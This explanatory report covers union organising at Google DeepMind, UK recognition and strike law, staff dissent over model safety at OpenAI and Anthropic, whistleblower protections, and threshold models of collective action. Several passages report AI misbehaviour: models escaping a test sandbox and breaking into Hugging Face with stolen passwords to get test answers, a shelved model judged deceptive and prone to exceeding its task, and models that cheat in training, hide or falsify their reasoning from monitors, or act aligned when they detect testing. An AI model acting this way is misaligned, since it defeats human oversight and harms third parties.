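*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 November that Google had meanwhile agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. The agreement gave Prospect access to the buildings but no right to bargain for anyone. It followed a change in the law that lets unions enter workplaces to recruit and organise members, though Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* notes that unions are not allowed to use this access to organise industrial action.

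At the start of December the ballot had no date. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organisers, said only that London staff would vote soon.

### How statutory recognition works

Most British employers that recognise a union do so voluntarily, and the statutory procedure is for those that refuse. Ashfords' *A guide to trade union reforms under Employment Rights Act 2025* sets out the opening timetable. The employer has ten working days to answer a request for recognition. If it proposes talks, the two sides have another 20 working days, or longer if they agree. After that, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The employer must then give the committee information about its workforce within five working days, and may face automatic recognition if it doesn't.

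The committee first decides whether to accept the application. At least 10 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit, the group the union would negotiate for, must already be union members. Until April 2026, a union also had to show that a majority of the unit was likely to support recognition, usually with a petition. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* reports that this requirement no longer applies, and that ministers can now reduce the membership threshold to as little as 2 per cent. To meet the current 10 per cent threshold, the DeepMind unions need about 100 to 120 members.

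Google and the unions must next agree on who belongs to the unit, or the committee will decide. In May the CWU referred to at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office, while WIRED reported roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles and Steinhorn gave a figure of 1,200. The CWU's technology branch is already in a similar dispute with the Wikimedia Foundation over the representation of managers among its UK staff. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives a hearing date of 29 October and an expected decision by 20 November, so that stage could take about three weeks, not counting the wait for the hearing.

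The same argument could easily arise at DeepMind, where many senior researchers lead teams. Unlike American law, British law does not exclude managers from a bargaining unit. Including them would bring in some of the people Google would find hardest to replace, but they might be less inclined to vote yes.

Once the unit is settled, everyone in it can vote, whether or not they belong to a union. Since 6 April 2026, a simple majority of the votes cast has been enough, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Before then, the yes votes also had to amount to 40 per cent of the whole unit, which at DeepMind would have meant up to 480 people. Now, if 300 of 1,200 voted, 151 could win recognition for everyone. The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped for a turnout above half. A higher turnout would help because executives could easily dismiss a union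 that an eighth of the staff had voted for.

People have used the word "vote" for several different steps in this campaign.

| Vote | Who takes part | What a yes vote decides | Threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' vote | CWU members at DeepMind | The union asks Google for recognition | None in law | 98 per cent in favour |
| Recognition ballot | Everyone in the bargaining unit | The CWU and Unite bargain for the whole unit | A majority of votes cast | Expected, no date |
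| Strike ballot | Members of the union calling the strike | The union may call a strike | A majority on a turnout of at least 50 per cent | None announced |

### What Google would have to discuss

If the unions win the recognition ballot, Google must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but it does not have to agree to anything or discuss any other subject. Organisers told Steinhorn that management's lawyers were already arguing that staff could not bargain over which contracts or technologies they worked on. Management is right that the law cannot compel Google to negotiate over those subjects, but a union may still raise them, because an employer and a union are free to bargain over anything they like.

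The unions' demands fall almost entirely outside the compulsory list. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* gives four: that Google end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore its old commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse on moral grounds to work on a project.

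Whether the unions could lawfully strike for any of these is a separate question, because a trade dispute can be about more subjects than compulsory bargaining covers. Those subjects include the allocation of work and recognition itself.

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it once it recognises the unions? | Could it be the basis of a lawful strike? |
|---|---|---|
| End military use by Israel and the United States | No | Almost certainly not, because it concerns customers, as in *BBC v Hearn* |
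| Restore the weapons and surveillance pledge | No | Probably not |
| Independent ethics body | No | Doubtful, unless its main job were to hear staff's objections to their own assignments |
| Individual right to refuse work | No | Probably, because it concerns what staff have to do |
| Recognition of the unions | Does not apply | Yes |

Even with the last two demands, a court would ask what the dispute was mainly about. The CWU's announcement in May presented recognition as a way of ending military use of Google's AI, and WIRED reported that the organisers would ask Google to leave its military contracts if they won recognition. Google's lawyers could quote both in seeking an injunction. To be safe from one, the unions would have to be willing to settle for a right of refusal while the contracts continued, and many of their supporters might not be.

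The right to refuse would also be the easiest demand to enforce. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it says in writing that it is. A weapons pledge restored in an ordinary agreement would therefore bind Google little more than the pledge it deleted in 2025. But a right to refuse could become a term of each employee's contract, which an engineer could then enforce in a court or tribunal.

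The right would do less to change deployment, though. If one engineer declines a military task, Google can give it to another, as it could have done when nine engineers refused to build the air gap in 2018. The right would affect what Google supplies only if so many people with scarce skills used it that a project stalled. Otherwise, it would mainly spare individuals from work they object to.

Some supporters hope that recognition will lead to more than the law requires. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage with "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in decisions on deployment or even on Alphabet's board. The organisers of the 2018 walkout also wanted a board seat, and Google never responded. A recognised union could ask again at every round of pay talks. Because Google's researchers are well paid, it might conceivably offer restraint on pay in return for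 a board seat or a say over contracts, though no British employer has to accept such a trade.

### Management and the staff opposed

Google has stuck to procedural arguments in public, saying that it values constructive dialogue, that employees should make "an informed decision" about joining a union, and that it has communicated openly with everyone. On the contracts, a Google spokeswoman said in April that the company was proud to support national security and agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A DeepMind employee quoted by Computer Weekly said leaders had repeatedly told staff that the work for Israel was only administrative. The employee thought even administrative help made the killing in Gaza cheaper and faster.

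The organisers told Steinhorn that management first argued that unions were undemocratic, but has since become "timid". They attribute this partly to the publicity around Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned in October. Liguori had worked on the union campaign, and she made public a clause in DeepMind's research contracts that bars employees for life from disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, Google is now considering amending the clause for existing staff. If it does, one person's resignation will have produced a concrete change before the union has won anything, although the change will affect what employees may say rather than what Google sells.

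Much less is known about staff who do not want a union. Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed", but gave no numbers or reasons. Employees could reasonably object that a union formed over Gaza and the Pentagon would speak for them on subjects where they disagree with it. The new majority rule makes this complaint more serious. Others may be content with their pay. A recognition ballot would count the staff who oppose a union, which no petition at Google has done.

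### Research strikes

In May the campaigners also raised the possibility of "research strikes". Computer Weekly says DeepMind employees around the world were considering these strikes, in which staff would stop doing work expected to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Nolan's report, based on the CWU's account, listed research strikes as part of the wider campaign, which could suggest that they had started. But an employee quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said only that staff "would discuss" one if Google ignored the union.

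No research strike has been reported. Liguori's one-person stoppage in April was not aimed at Gemini in particular. On 1 December she told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

The idea suits this kind of work in some ways. A researcher who attends meetings but offers no useful ideas for a month is harder to spot than a stopped production line, and looks much like one having a bad month. Google would have trouble identifying participants, let alone proving what they had done. But the strikers would also struggle to show Google, the press or one another that anything was happening. Executives might not notice the missing improvements until the next model was late, and several of DeepMind's models were already late that summer for other reasons.

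A research strike without a ballot would be a poor choice legally. In Britain, refusing part of the job is industrial action, like a full stoppage, and the ballot paper has to ask about it separately. An employer can also refuse partial work and withhold the whole day's pay. If union members took part without their union's backing, section 237 could bar everyone's unfair dismissal claims. DeepMind's American staff would be worse off still, because US law rarely protects partial strikes.

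A properly balloted research strike would avoid most of these problems. Non-members could join it with the same protection from dismissal as union members. The strike would still have to be over an issue the law allows, and the military use of Gemini probably isn't one.

### How long a voted strike would take

The unions do not need recognition before they call a strike. They could ballot their members now, for example over Google's refusal to recognise them. The law sets no fixed voting period, but suppose the ballot opened on Monday 7 December 2026 and ran for two weeks.

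1. On 7 December the unions notify Google that they will hold a strike ballot.
2. On 14 December, after the required week, voting opens.
3. On 28 December voting closes.
4. On 29 December the unions announce the result and give ten days' notice of a strike.
5. On 8 January 2027 the strike can begin.

That makes 32 days. Few organisers would choose to hold a ballot over Christmas, when turnout could fall below half and make the result invalid. With four weeks for voting, the strike would begin on 22 January, after 46 days. Each union would have to ballot its own members, and both would first need time to check membership lists and settle on a demand.

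The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) on 12 November, 199 days after the Pentagon deal was first reported on 27 April. They had sent Google their recognition request eight days after the report, and Google refused it 14 days later. Talks and preparation took up the remaining 177 days. Under the statutory timetable the unions could have applied in mid-June if they had not agreed to keep talking, so the law caused only a small part of the delay.

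A strike ballot begun the day after the deal became public could have led to a stoppage by mid-June. Staff learned of the contract only after Google had signed it, so strikers would have had to make the company reopen it. OpenAI reopened its own contract within three days, but no lawful British strike can begin that quickly, even when the union already has a mandate.

Waiting for recognition would make the timetable much longer. If the recognition ballot took place in mid-March 2027 and the unions started a strike ballot the next day, they could strike in mid-April at the earliest, almost a year after the Pentagon deal. They would probably bargain for months first.

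The organisers probably have sensible reasons for going slowly. A strike by a hundred people out of more than a thousand would show how few supporters they had, and might frighten off colleagues whose votes they need for recognition. They also want the union to outlast the Pentagon contract, and told WIRED that they hoped staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK would copy their method. The delay may well be worthwhile as preparation for the next dispute, especially if the union wins a right to be told about contracts in advance.

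Organisers told Steinhorn, however, that staff should unionise now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. They think they are in a strong position for now, because DeepMind worries about losing people and has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori argued that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their developers "cannot afford strikes". She may be overstating the immediate effect, since a long strike would harm the next model more than the current one. A model Google has already released would not stop working because London researchers went on strike, and DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe whose staff could cover some of the work.

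### The security guards' vote

A much larger group of workers at AI companies' offices has already held a strike vote. On 2 September 2026, the union SEIU-United Service Workers West announced that about 14,000 security officers in California had authorised a strike. They guard buildings used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce, but work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that they had been negotiating for about five months over higher wages, better healthcare and more training.

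None of the guards' demands concerned AI models or who uses them. The guards already have a union that their employers bargain with, which DeepMind's organisers are still trying to get, and labour law clearly covers the subject of their dispute. The union called the planned action an unfair-labour-practice strike, but the label alone does not protect the guards from permanent replacement. If the case came before the labour board, the union would have to show that the contractors had broken the law and that this was a reason for the strike.

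The vote authorised a strike but did not start one, and when the union announced the result, it did not say whether or when the guards would walk out. The dispute had already disrupted one AI developer. In the last week of August, Allied Universal warned of an imminent strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home on the Monday and Tuesday. The union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike on those days. Anthropic had to close its office to most of its staff on both days, but they could still develop its models from home.

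## Dissent over model safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

The organisers at Google DeepMind object mainly to who uses Google's models. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued more about whether particular models are safe to release to anyone, or even to train. Until 2026, people who lost those arguments usually left their company.

### The exit that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving with several colleagues. Seven former employees founded Anthropic the following year. Wright (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders were neglecting safety to win market share. Amodei gave a milder account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group had objected to commercial products as such, since he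 had helped to sell GPT-3. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group, but they do not seem to have used the threat of leaving to seek a concession. OpenAI lost several of the people who had built GPT-3, then its most advanced language model, but it kept selling access to the model and released ChatGPT less than two years later.

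The founders could now make their own deployment decisions. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available systems.

That restraint lasted about a year, and the exit also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race towards AI that improves itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He thought strong pressure from Anthropic had led OpenAI to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora. Although Coxon had just resigned in protest, and other companies would surely have competed with OpenAI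 anyway, it is hard to argue that the founders slowed AI down by leaving.

### The 2024 departures and the exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever helped dismiss Sam Altman that November. He and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August.

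At the end of May OpenAI created a board safety committee that included Altman. In September it removed him from the committee and said the remaining members could delay a release over safety concerns. The resignations probably helped bring this about, but US senators were also questioning OpenAI about its safety practices that summer.

The departures had a clearer effect on what former employees could say. OpenAI gave staff much of their pay as equity. It asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal this promise. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth.

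Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox that May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that they could keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

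OpenAI gave up little by making this concession, and the clause would have been very awkward to defend in public. The change still mattered for safety, because former employees are often the only people who can describe a developer's practices without risking their jobs. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to abandon such agreements and to let staff report risks anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

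### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter with far more signers, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and passed 1,200 the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety.

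The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", by which they meant AI systems taking over AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, though some headlines described the letter as a call for a slowdown, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

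They published it days after OpenAI disclosed a serious security breach. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They used stolen passwords and other exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

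The signers argued mainly that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, so they wanted a way to apply the same limits to every company and check compliance. Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that companies should start designing such arrangements themselves before the government got involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said on a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment. In September, after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, President Trump called the idea a "HOAX" that would only help China, Wright reported.

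The letter was unusual as staff pressure because the signers' employers agreed with it and someone else had to act. In its safety policy, OpenAI has pledged to pause development if risk reaches a "critical" level, until it has better controls. The letter did not mention this pledge. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach may have reached that level, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Staff could have made a sharper demand by asking OpenAI to say publicly whether the pledge applied, much as the organisers of the Dragonfly strike fund asked Google to follow its own privacy rules. OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model after the breach.

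### A resignation, and colleagues who agreed but stayed

On 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped.

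Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety lead, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). CNN counted dozens of people across the industry who publicly supported Coxon. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, would give up all their equity for a one per cent better chance of survival, and expected many colleagues to feel the same.

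There is no sign that any of them resigned with Coxon, or that Anthropic punished them for speaking. Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation and proposed placing independent watchdogs inside AI companies, which Altman and Elon Musk accepted. Coxon's post, viewed more than 170 million times in ten days, may have led Amodei to act sooner, but he had already signed the July letter and needed little persuading. As Wright points out, the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, and they kept training more powerful models.

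### What influential researchers changed

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 2 October, reported that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other developers. The researchers had leverage because there were so few of them. The most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep such people.

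The researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

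These people were describing their own influence, so they may have exaggerated it. OpenAI said it based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology, and other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a public backlash. However, one source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Even if the researchers deserve full credit, these changes all concerned politics and regulation, and none stopped a model from being deployed.

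A second account, published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Researchers described models that cheated to score well in training, and that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. Some staff thought these problems were fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several said executives were out of touch with the danger.

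OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Anonymous interviews cannot show how many employees share these fears or how many would act on them.

There is no known walkout or joint resignation threat over a model's safety at either company. Neither Curi nor Mills mentions one, although both wrote about the people who would have organised it. A few senior researchers could have made a private threat that never reached the press. The nearest known case is Anthropic's founding, when people left OpenAI together without making a public demand.

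Campaign groups outside the AI companies, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Public Citizen, organised the "national walkout" on 20 October 2026 and called on the general public to join. The campaign page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quoted Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Altman as evidence of the danger, so the insiders' warnings helped to mobilise other people. But members of the public, unlike staff, cannot withhold work that an AI developer needs.

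### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

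The evidence that staff pressure caused this decision is very weak. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says that researchers raised concerns during internal testing, but doing so was part of their job, and nothing suggests that they threatened to stop work or leave. Four days later, Curi's sources listed the changes they thought staff had won at OpenAI, and the cancellation of Astra was not among them. If researchers had forced executives to shelve the company's next flagship, these sources would have had strong reason to mention it.

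Staff may have influenced the decision indirectly. Coxon had resigned less than three weeks earlier, and an executive who feared losing more researchers would have hesitated to overrule the safety team. The Hugging Face breach explains the decision at least as well, because OpenAI could hardly release a model known to exceed its instructions two months after two other models had broken into another company. The shelving also interrupted OpenAI's releases only briefly. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

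### Why safety is harder to protest about

Few people see an unreleased model's test results, and those who do usually cannot share them. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. It is unclear whether the three were trying to warn anyone, but colleagues considering a warning could easily have reached the same conclusion.

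The test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in September that models increasingly detect when people are testing them and may seem aligned when they are not. A model could pass every test and still frighten the people who ran them, so it is difficult for staff to agree on a demand. Engineers at Google could all ask for the same contract to end, but researchers looking at the same model may reasonably disagree about whether it needs another month of work or should not exist.

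Even a successful campaign against a release might not remove the danger, because the developer can keep using the model internally. The model that helped break into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Companies also have good reasons to keep such models running. An Anthropic mathematician, for instance, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." To prevent both internal use and public release, staff would have to ask the company to stop training the model, which would cost it far more than a delayed launch.

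People who resign lose access to new evidence. Coxon can describe what he saw up to September 2026, but Hubinger can see how the next model behaves and argue about it in meetings. Departing researchers may also do similar work for a competitor. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he decided that both were irresponsible. He avoided helping another rival by leaving the industry, though he said online that he had "no idea" what he would do next. Staff who wait for a better moment may have less influence if models can replace many of them by then, which some staff told CNN would soon be possible.

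### Whistleblowing as a way to act without leaving

If the law works as intended, a whistleblower can report a danger and keep both the job and access to the evidence. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. Catastrophic risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by escaping its developer's control.

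SB 53 fills part of a gap in American labour law because it can protect employees who make a report purely out of concern for other people. The nurses at the Waters of Orchard Park had no such protection. The Act also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI models.

SB 53's protection, however, covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Hubinger would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not posts on social media. Other staff may be able to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety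 policies they publish, an employee who believed that a company had ignored its promise to pause could report that as a suspected breach of the law.

| | Report under SB 53 | Walkout over safety | Public resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Good for staff who work on catastrophic risk | Doubtful, because the subject may not qualify | None for the job itself |
| Sharing confidential test results | Allowed with officials and some people in the company | Not protected | Usually barred by confidentiality agreements |
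| Access to later evidence | Kept | Kept, unless the employer dismisses the participants | Lost |
| Pressure on the developer | Investigation and possible fines | Lost work and publicity | Lost skills and publicity |

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the employee who reported the concern monthly and inform its directors and officers quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. In 2023, such a channel might have given OpenAI's directors a source of safety information other than Altman.

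A report cannot by itself stop a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for these companies, and the Act does not require the state to approve a model before its developer uses it. British law protects a wider range of staff, since any worker can report a danger to someone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest, but it does not let them block a model either.

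Staff could combine a report with a walkout. An official who receives the confidential evidence can investigate it, which protesters cannot do. If the company then punished the person who made the report, colleagues could walk out over that punishment, and their legal position would be stronger than if they were objecting to the model.

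## What gives staff action its force

Colleagues will walk out over a punished whistleblower only if they expect enough others to join them, and the employer will back down only if holding out looks worse than giving in. The 2018 Google walkout easily met the first condition, with about 20,000 people taking part, but it won almost nothing that limited executives' control. OpenAI's staff met both conditions in 2023, when nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to resign.

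### How one person can stop a protest spreading

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), analysed decisions such as whether to join a riot, where the risk to each person depends on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join first. Somebody with a threshold of zero will act alone, while somebody with a lot to lose may wait for nearly everyone else. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. At an AI developer, engineers whose visas depend on their jobs probably have higher thresholds too.

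In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot ends with one rioter, because everybody else is waiting for at least two people to start. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

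The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. Thresholds that follow a bell curve can give equally abrupt results. If the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 12, the rule predicts that about four people in 100 will take part. If the standard deviation is 13, practically everyone will. The average person is no keener in the second crowd, but it has slightly more people who are willing to go early.

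A low turnout is therefore poor evidence that staff don't care. The model leaves out a good deal, including why people have the thresholds they do. It also counts every participant equally, whereas a respected team leader may sway more people than ten strangers. But its central idea fits what organisers describe. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. One became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing colleagues do so on the office messaging service.

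### Letters, ballots and conditional pledges

An open letter spreads much like the riot in Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior", because people can see who has signed before they decide. In the paper's first crowd of 100, one person riots unprompted, another joins after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on until everyone is rioting. The second crowd is identical except that the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two, so the riot stops at one person. If the staff of an AI company had the same thresholds for signing as the second crowd had for rioting, their letter would stall at one signature.

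A conditional pledge could get a different result from the same people. Each person privately promises to walk out if at least a certain number of others do, and the organisers count the promises only after collecting them all. In the second crowd nobody asks for more than 99 others, so all 100 can walk out with everyone's condition met. This works because a group can have more than one stable turnout, a result that the economist Thomas Schelling reached at about the same time as Granovetter, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. A letter that starts with no signatures stops at the lowest stable turnout, while a pledge can reach the highest directly.

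The pledge depends heavily on trust. Somebody has to hold the list, and if it leaks, the employer learns who signed before enough people have joined to protect them. Nothing forces signers to keep their promise, either. The Dragonfly strike pledge at Google was conditional on what the company did, not on how many people joined. The senior Google staff who privately told Alex Turner they would back Jeff Dean came closer to making their action depend on other people's, but their condition was that one particular person went first.

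A secret ballot lets people register support without waiting for colleagues or showing their managers how they voted. Those who vote yes must still strike in public, but if 60 people in 100 vote to strike and their colleagues believe they mean it, anyone who needs no more than 60 colleagues to strike with them has reason to join at once. Britain's 50 per cent turnout rule also makes a ballot slightly like a conditional pledge, because a member who votes yes is unlikely to end up striking with only a handful of others.

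| | Open letter | Secret ballot | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know when they decide | Who has signed so far | Nothing certain about how others will vote | That they need not act unless enough others do |
| How it can fail | It stalls before reaching people with higher thresholds | People vote yes but go to work | People break their promises, or the list leaks |
| What the employer learns | Names, and the count as it grows | The total | Nothing until the organisers announce the result |

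Organisers can also check where support is weak before they risk a stoppage. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes the "structure tests" recommended by the labour organiser Jane McAlevey. Organisers ask everyone to do something small, such as wearing a particular colour on the same day, and check which teams take part. If hardly anyone in a department does, organisers need to have more conversations there before a walkout.

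### When the employer gives way

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition of bargaining power from research on unions: how much each side can hurt the other by holding out, and how well it can escape or bear the harm to itself. For an employer deciding whether to give in, a simple inequality expresses the same idea:

p × (S + D) > V + R.

Here p is the employer's estimate of the chance that staff will carry out their threat, S is the loss from the stoppage, and D is the loss from departures. On the right side, V is what the disputed decision is worth to the company, and R is the loss from setting a precedent, including the campaigns a concession might encourage and the customers it might worry. The employer gives way if the left side is larger.

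Bad publicity also belongs on the left side, but outside the brackets, because it can hurt a company even if everyone keeps working. It was probably the greatest harm Google faced over Maven. Belfield argues that companies selling to the public are more exposed to it than a company like Palantir, which depends on large clients.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a contract is worth $60 million to a developer and the precedent of giving in to staff would cost it another $20 million. Staff would then have to threaten an expected loss of more than $80 million to give the developer a financial reason to drop the contract.

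Suppose a thousand employees who are fairly easy to replace threaten to stop work for a week, and 100 of them also threaten to resign. The stoppage would cost $10,000 per person, or $10 million in all, and replacing those who resign would cost $150,000 each, or $15 million. Executives think there is an 80 per cent chance that staff will carry out both threats, which makes the expected loss $20 million, and they refuse the staff's demand.

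Suppose ten researchers threaten to resign unless their company meets a demand that would cost it between $50 million and $100 million. Their departure would delay the next model by two months, at $100 million a month. Executives think there is only a 50 per cent chance that the researchers will leave, but the expected loss is still $100 million, so the company gives way. If it could first prepare colleagues to take over and cut the delay to one month, the expected loss would fall to $50 million and it would refuse.

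In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind likewise said that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them. Workers can also be hard to replace because of their position in the production process. Boag and colleagues recount McAlevey's example of a Smithfield pork plant, where the livestock workers could stop the whole factory by leaving the hogs on the trucks, which would also block a major highway.

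It is less clear who could do the same at an AI developer. Belfield thought technology companies were vulnerable because their products need continuous maintenance. Boag and colleagues replied, in effect, that a company suffers no acute harm at first when engineers stop fixing bugs and building features. They are probably right about short stoppages, since the lost work in 2018 hardly affected Google. The people who keep a large training run going may be an exception.

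Boag and colleagues also adopt McAlevey's rule that "High concession costs require high power." In 2019 hundreds of employees of GitHub, Microsoft's service for sharing code, asked it to drop a contract with the US immigration agency ICE. More than 700 outside developers supported them, a tiny share of GitHub's tens of millions of users, and the campaign failed. About 50 academics succeeded in 2018 when they refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university they suspected of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons, though it gave up almost nothing by saying so if it had no plans to develop them.

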